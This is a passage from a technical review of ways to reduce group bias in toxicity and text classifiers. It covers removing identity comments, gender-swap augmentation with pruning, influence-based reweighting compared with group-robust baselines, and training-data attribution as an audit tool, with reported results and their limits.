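Balancing the groups that showed the gap did not help, because the shortcut that caused the gap remained. Removing the shortcut helped both groups, and it helped the worse-served group more. Fairness influence uses the groups only to define the gap and does not assume that balancing them is the right fix. This could be an advantage when the cause of the gap is unknown, but Alloula and colleagues did not test an attribution method.

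### What deleting text about a group loses

A crude way to stop a classifier from associating a group with toxicity is to remove every training comment that mentions the group. Bikkanur and Zorian tried this on CivilComments in *Debiasing Personal Identities in Toxicity Classification* (2019). They fine-tuned one BERT model on 360,975 comments with little or no identity content and another on a mixed sample of the same size.

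Overall AUC was nearly the same, at 0.973 without identity comments and 0.970 with them. The table compares the two models in three other ways. Each figure is the chance that the model scores a toxic comment higher than a harmless one, with the mixed model listed first and the identity-free model second.

| Identity | Both comments mention it | Only the harmless comment does | Only the toxic comment does |
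|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexual | 0.861 → 0.817 | 0.87 → 0.944 | 0.973 → 0.927 |
| Black | 0.866 → 0.837 | 0.85 → 0.913 | 0.977 → 0.955 |
| Muslim | 0.870 → 0.870 | 0.88 → 0.953 | 0.975 → 0.938 |
| Christian | 0.938 → 0.927 | 0.936 → 0.973 | 0.973 → 0.935 |
| Female | 0.937 → 0.927 | 0.955 → 0.954 | 0.959 → 0.960 |

When trained without identity comments, the model was less likely to overrate harmless comments about most groups and more likely to underrate abuse of them. It also became worse at distinguishing harmless comments from abuse for seven of the nine identities tested, and no better for the other two. Abuse often depends on the group it targets, and a model trained without examples cannot reliably identify which remarks are hostile.

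Bikkanur and Zorian suggest that the identity-free data also contained a smaller share of toxic comments. They report 13 harmless comments for each toxic one in that data, and the counts they list give about 11.5 for the mixed data, so class balance probably explains little of the difference. The ratio of 5 that they give for the mixed data applies only to its identity comments. They report one model of each kind, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

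The middle column is also evidence that fine-tuning examples cause the gap. If BERT had learned in pre-training to treat mentions of gay people or Muslims as toxic, removing comments that mention them from the fine-tuning data should not have helped so much. Attribution would let a developer remove fewer of these comments, but the ones it selects can still include correctly labelled abuse that the classifier needs.

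### Swapping gendered words and pruning the copies

Another option is to add text through counterfactual data augmentation, which copies every training example, swaps the gendered words and keeps the label, so that gender no longer predicts the answer. This doubles the dataset. In *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet* (2023), Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues looked for the copies that matter most.

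Their gender equity score measures how much the model's output changes when the gendered words in a text change:

$$GE(s) = \lVert f(s) - f(\tilde{s}) \rVert_2$$

Here s is the original text, s̃ is the swapped copy, and f gives the model's scores for the two classes before conversion to probabilities. Changing "king" to "queen" in one insult gave a score of 0.36. A text without gendered words or names always scores zero. Zayed and colleagues calculate the scores after one pass through the training data and average them over several random starting points. This takes much less computation than an influence function. It measures how much the swap changes the model's output, but it doesn't measure how training on the text affects the gap.

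The pruning then has three steps:

1. Keep a random 30%, 40% or 50% of the original texts.
2. Add the copies with the highest scores, up to 50% of all copies.
3. Train on each combination and choose the one with the best demographic parity among those that lose no more than 3% in AUC.

The final training set is at most half as large as the fully augmented one. Zayed and colleagues tested this with BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks, using five random seeds. The tasks were finding sexism in 16,907 tweets, toxicity in 159,686 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, and toxicity in 125,000 comments sampled from CivilComments, which they call the "Jigsaw" dataset.

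In every case, the pruned data produced fairer models than full augmentation, as measured by demographic parity, equalised odds and equal opportunity. It also beat a method that replaces each text with its copy with a 50% chance. Choosing the copies with the lowest scores gave the worst fairness, which is good evidence that the ranking matters. But random pruning also did fairly well compared with the two standard methods.

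The 3% limit on AUC loss was a condition for choosing the settings, so it does not show that fairness can be improved with little loss of accuracy. The limit is also loose for an accurate model, because a 3% fall from an AUC of 0.98 raises the chance of ranking a toxic comment below a harmless one from 2% to about 5%. The pruning result was selected from 18 combinations, while full augmentation had only one version, which gives pruning an advantage even if the scores are useless.

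The fairness measures are narrower here than elsewhere. They compare predictions on artificial sentences before and after a gender swap, and the added copies train the model to ignore that swap. Most of the plotted parity differences were already below four points. The results do not show whether errors on real comments about women and men became more equal.

Zayed and colleagues also compared their score with simple importance scores from earlier work on efficient training. These rank examples by the size of the model's error, the length of the gradient, or how often the model switches from a right answer to a wrong one during training. When they added copies to the full original data, their score usually improved parity fastest. With RoBERTa on the Wikipedia comments, the error and gradient scores did about as well as theirs.

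Importance scores can also make a dataset less balanced. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) finds that random selection often beats pruning methods outside the setting they were designed for. On a hate-speech task, without a constraint to balance the labels, the gradient method LESS selected very few hateful examples until it could keep 90% of the data.

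### Attribution compared with other methods on text

The closest recent head-to-head comparison comes from Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*. Their method, GSR, first trains the whole model on about 90% of the training data. It then freezes everything except the last layer and repeats three steps on the remaining 10%:

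1. Train the last layer on the weighted examples.
2. Calculate each example's influence on the loss of every group in a labelled target set, counting groups with high losses more.
3. Lower the weights of examples that raise this combined loss, and raise the weights of those that reduce it.

Restricting the second stage to one layer makes its loss convex, so the influence calculation can use the exact Hessian. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The CivilComments groups combine eight identities with the two labels, and the MultiNLI groups depend on negation words.

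| Method | Group labels needed | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 55.6% | 65.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set | 69.3% | 72.6% |
| DFR | Validation set | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| GSR without the Hessian | Validation set | 68.9% | 74.7% |
| GSR | Validation set | 71.7% | 78.5% |
| Sampling all groups equally | Training and validation sets | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation sets | 70.0% | 77.7% |

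On CivilComments, equal sampling did as well as GSR, given the variation between runs, so balancing is a strong alternative for toxicity data if every training comment has a group label. GSR beat DFR, which needs the same labels, by only 1.6 points on CivilComments. Equal sampling did much worse than GSR on MultiNLI. It also did poorly there in experiments by Jain and colleagues, reaching 68.4% compared with 76.0% for D3M. GSR also lowered average accuracy, and its results don't cover influence scores for a fully fine-tuned model.

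No 2026 study appears to have repeated this comparison for gaps between groups in text. In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) tested worst-group training on BERT and similar models, but not attribution. On StereoSet, where a stereotype score of 50 is ideal, BERT scored 59.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, 59.8 with GroupDRO and 52.3 with their own variant. They trained each model once, and StereoSet measures a preference for stereotypes, not unequal errors between groups.

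Simple methods also give mixed results. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang and colleagues applied six of them to BERT on CivilComments, and none improved every fairness measure. In comments about Black and White people, changing the group mentioned shifted the model's probability by an average of 3.2 points without word swapping and 0.5 points with it. But word swapping also widened the gap between the two groups in the share of abusive comments missed, from 10.0 points to 18.5, and lowered accuracy from 78.4% to 76.8%. A model can therefore respond little to the swapped words and still treat real comments about the groups differently.

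*Data-Centric Explainable Debiasing for Improving Fairness in Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) extends word swapping beyond group words by searching for other words that strongly affect a biased model's decisions. Studies of edited text also need to compare fine-tuning on debiased text with fine-tuning on the unchanged text. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) notes that several earlier studies did not make this comparison, so the extra training itself could explain their gains.

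Adding a fairness penalty to the training loss also takes little computation. In the Fair-IJ experiments with a linear head, directly penalising the gap reduced the equalised-odds difference about as well as attribution did. Wang and colleagues penalised the model's reliance on identity words, which consistently reduced differences between groups in the rate of missed abuse, usually with little loss of accuracy.

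A text classifier may be best for finding openly harmful training examples. Jiao and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve. WildGuard, a safety classifier, scored 0.827, and 0.817 when the data also contained safe examples in a similar style. Adding those examples lowered the scores of two attribution methods much more. With Llama-3.2-1B, LESS fell from 0.695 to 0.481 and EK-FAC from 0.609 to 0.334. However, a safety classifier is not designed to flag an accurate obituary or a harmless remark about the weather, which can also widen a gap between groups.

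### Attribution as an audit tool

Attribution gives a developer a ranked list of training examples to read. Balancing, worst-group training and penalties change the model without producing such a list. When Jain and colleagues looked at the types of face image with the worst scores, they found many labelling errors, which a developer can correct in the training data. Even a developer who chooses not to remove examples, or isn't allowed to, can use the list to decide where to check labels or collect more data.

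Attribution needs group labels only for the validation set, while equal sampling and GroupDRO need them for the training set. This is a reason to prefer attribution over those two methods, but not over DFR or Just Train Twice, which have the same requirement as attribution.

A high influence rank is a reason to inspect a training example, but it doesn't prove that the example is faulty. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled data to check whether influential examples had properties relevant to the output. On average they did, but some didn't directly show the relevant property, and the share that did varied between tasks. The tests covered grammar and factual knowledge, so the share for group bias is unknown.

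Reviewers may see a pattern in any list of comments about a sensitive subject. To guard against this, a developer can mix the 200 top-ranked comments with 200 random ones and hide the ranks. If reviewers find wrong labels in 30 of the top-ranked comments and 28 of the random ones, the ranking has not helped them find label errors.

Explanations based on input words can supply information missing from the list. They estimate how much each word in a comment contributed to a prediction, without using the training data. Wang and colleagues used one such method to pick the half of Qwen3-4B's predictions that relied most on racial identity words. Changing the group shifted the model's probability by an average of 5.0 points for these predictions and 0.1 for the rest. When prompted directly, Qwen3-4B labeled only 86 of the same 4,000 predictions as biased, and changing the group affected those less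 than the others. An auditor could use word-level explanations to find suspicious predictions, then use attribution to look for the training comments behind them.
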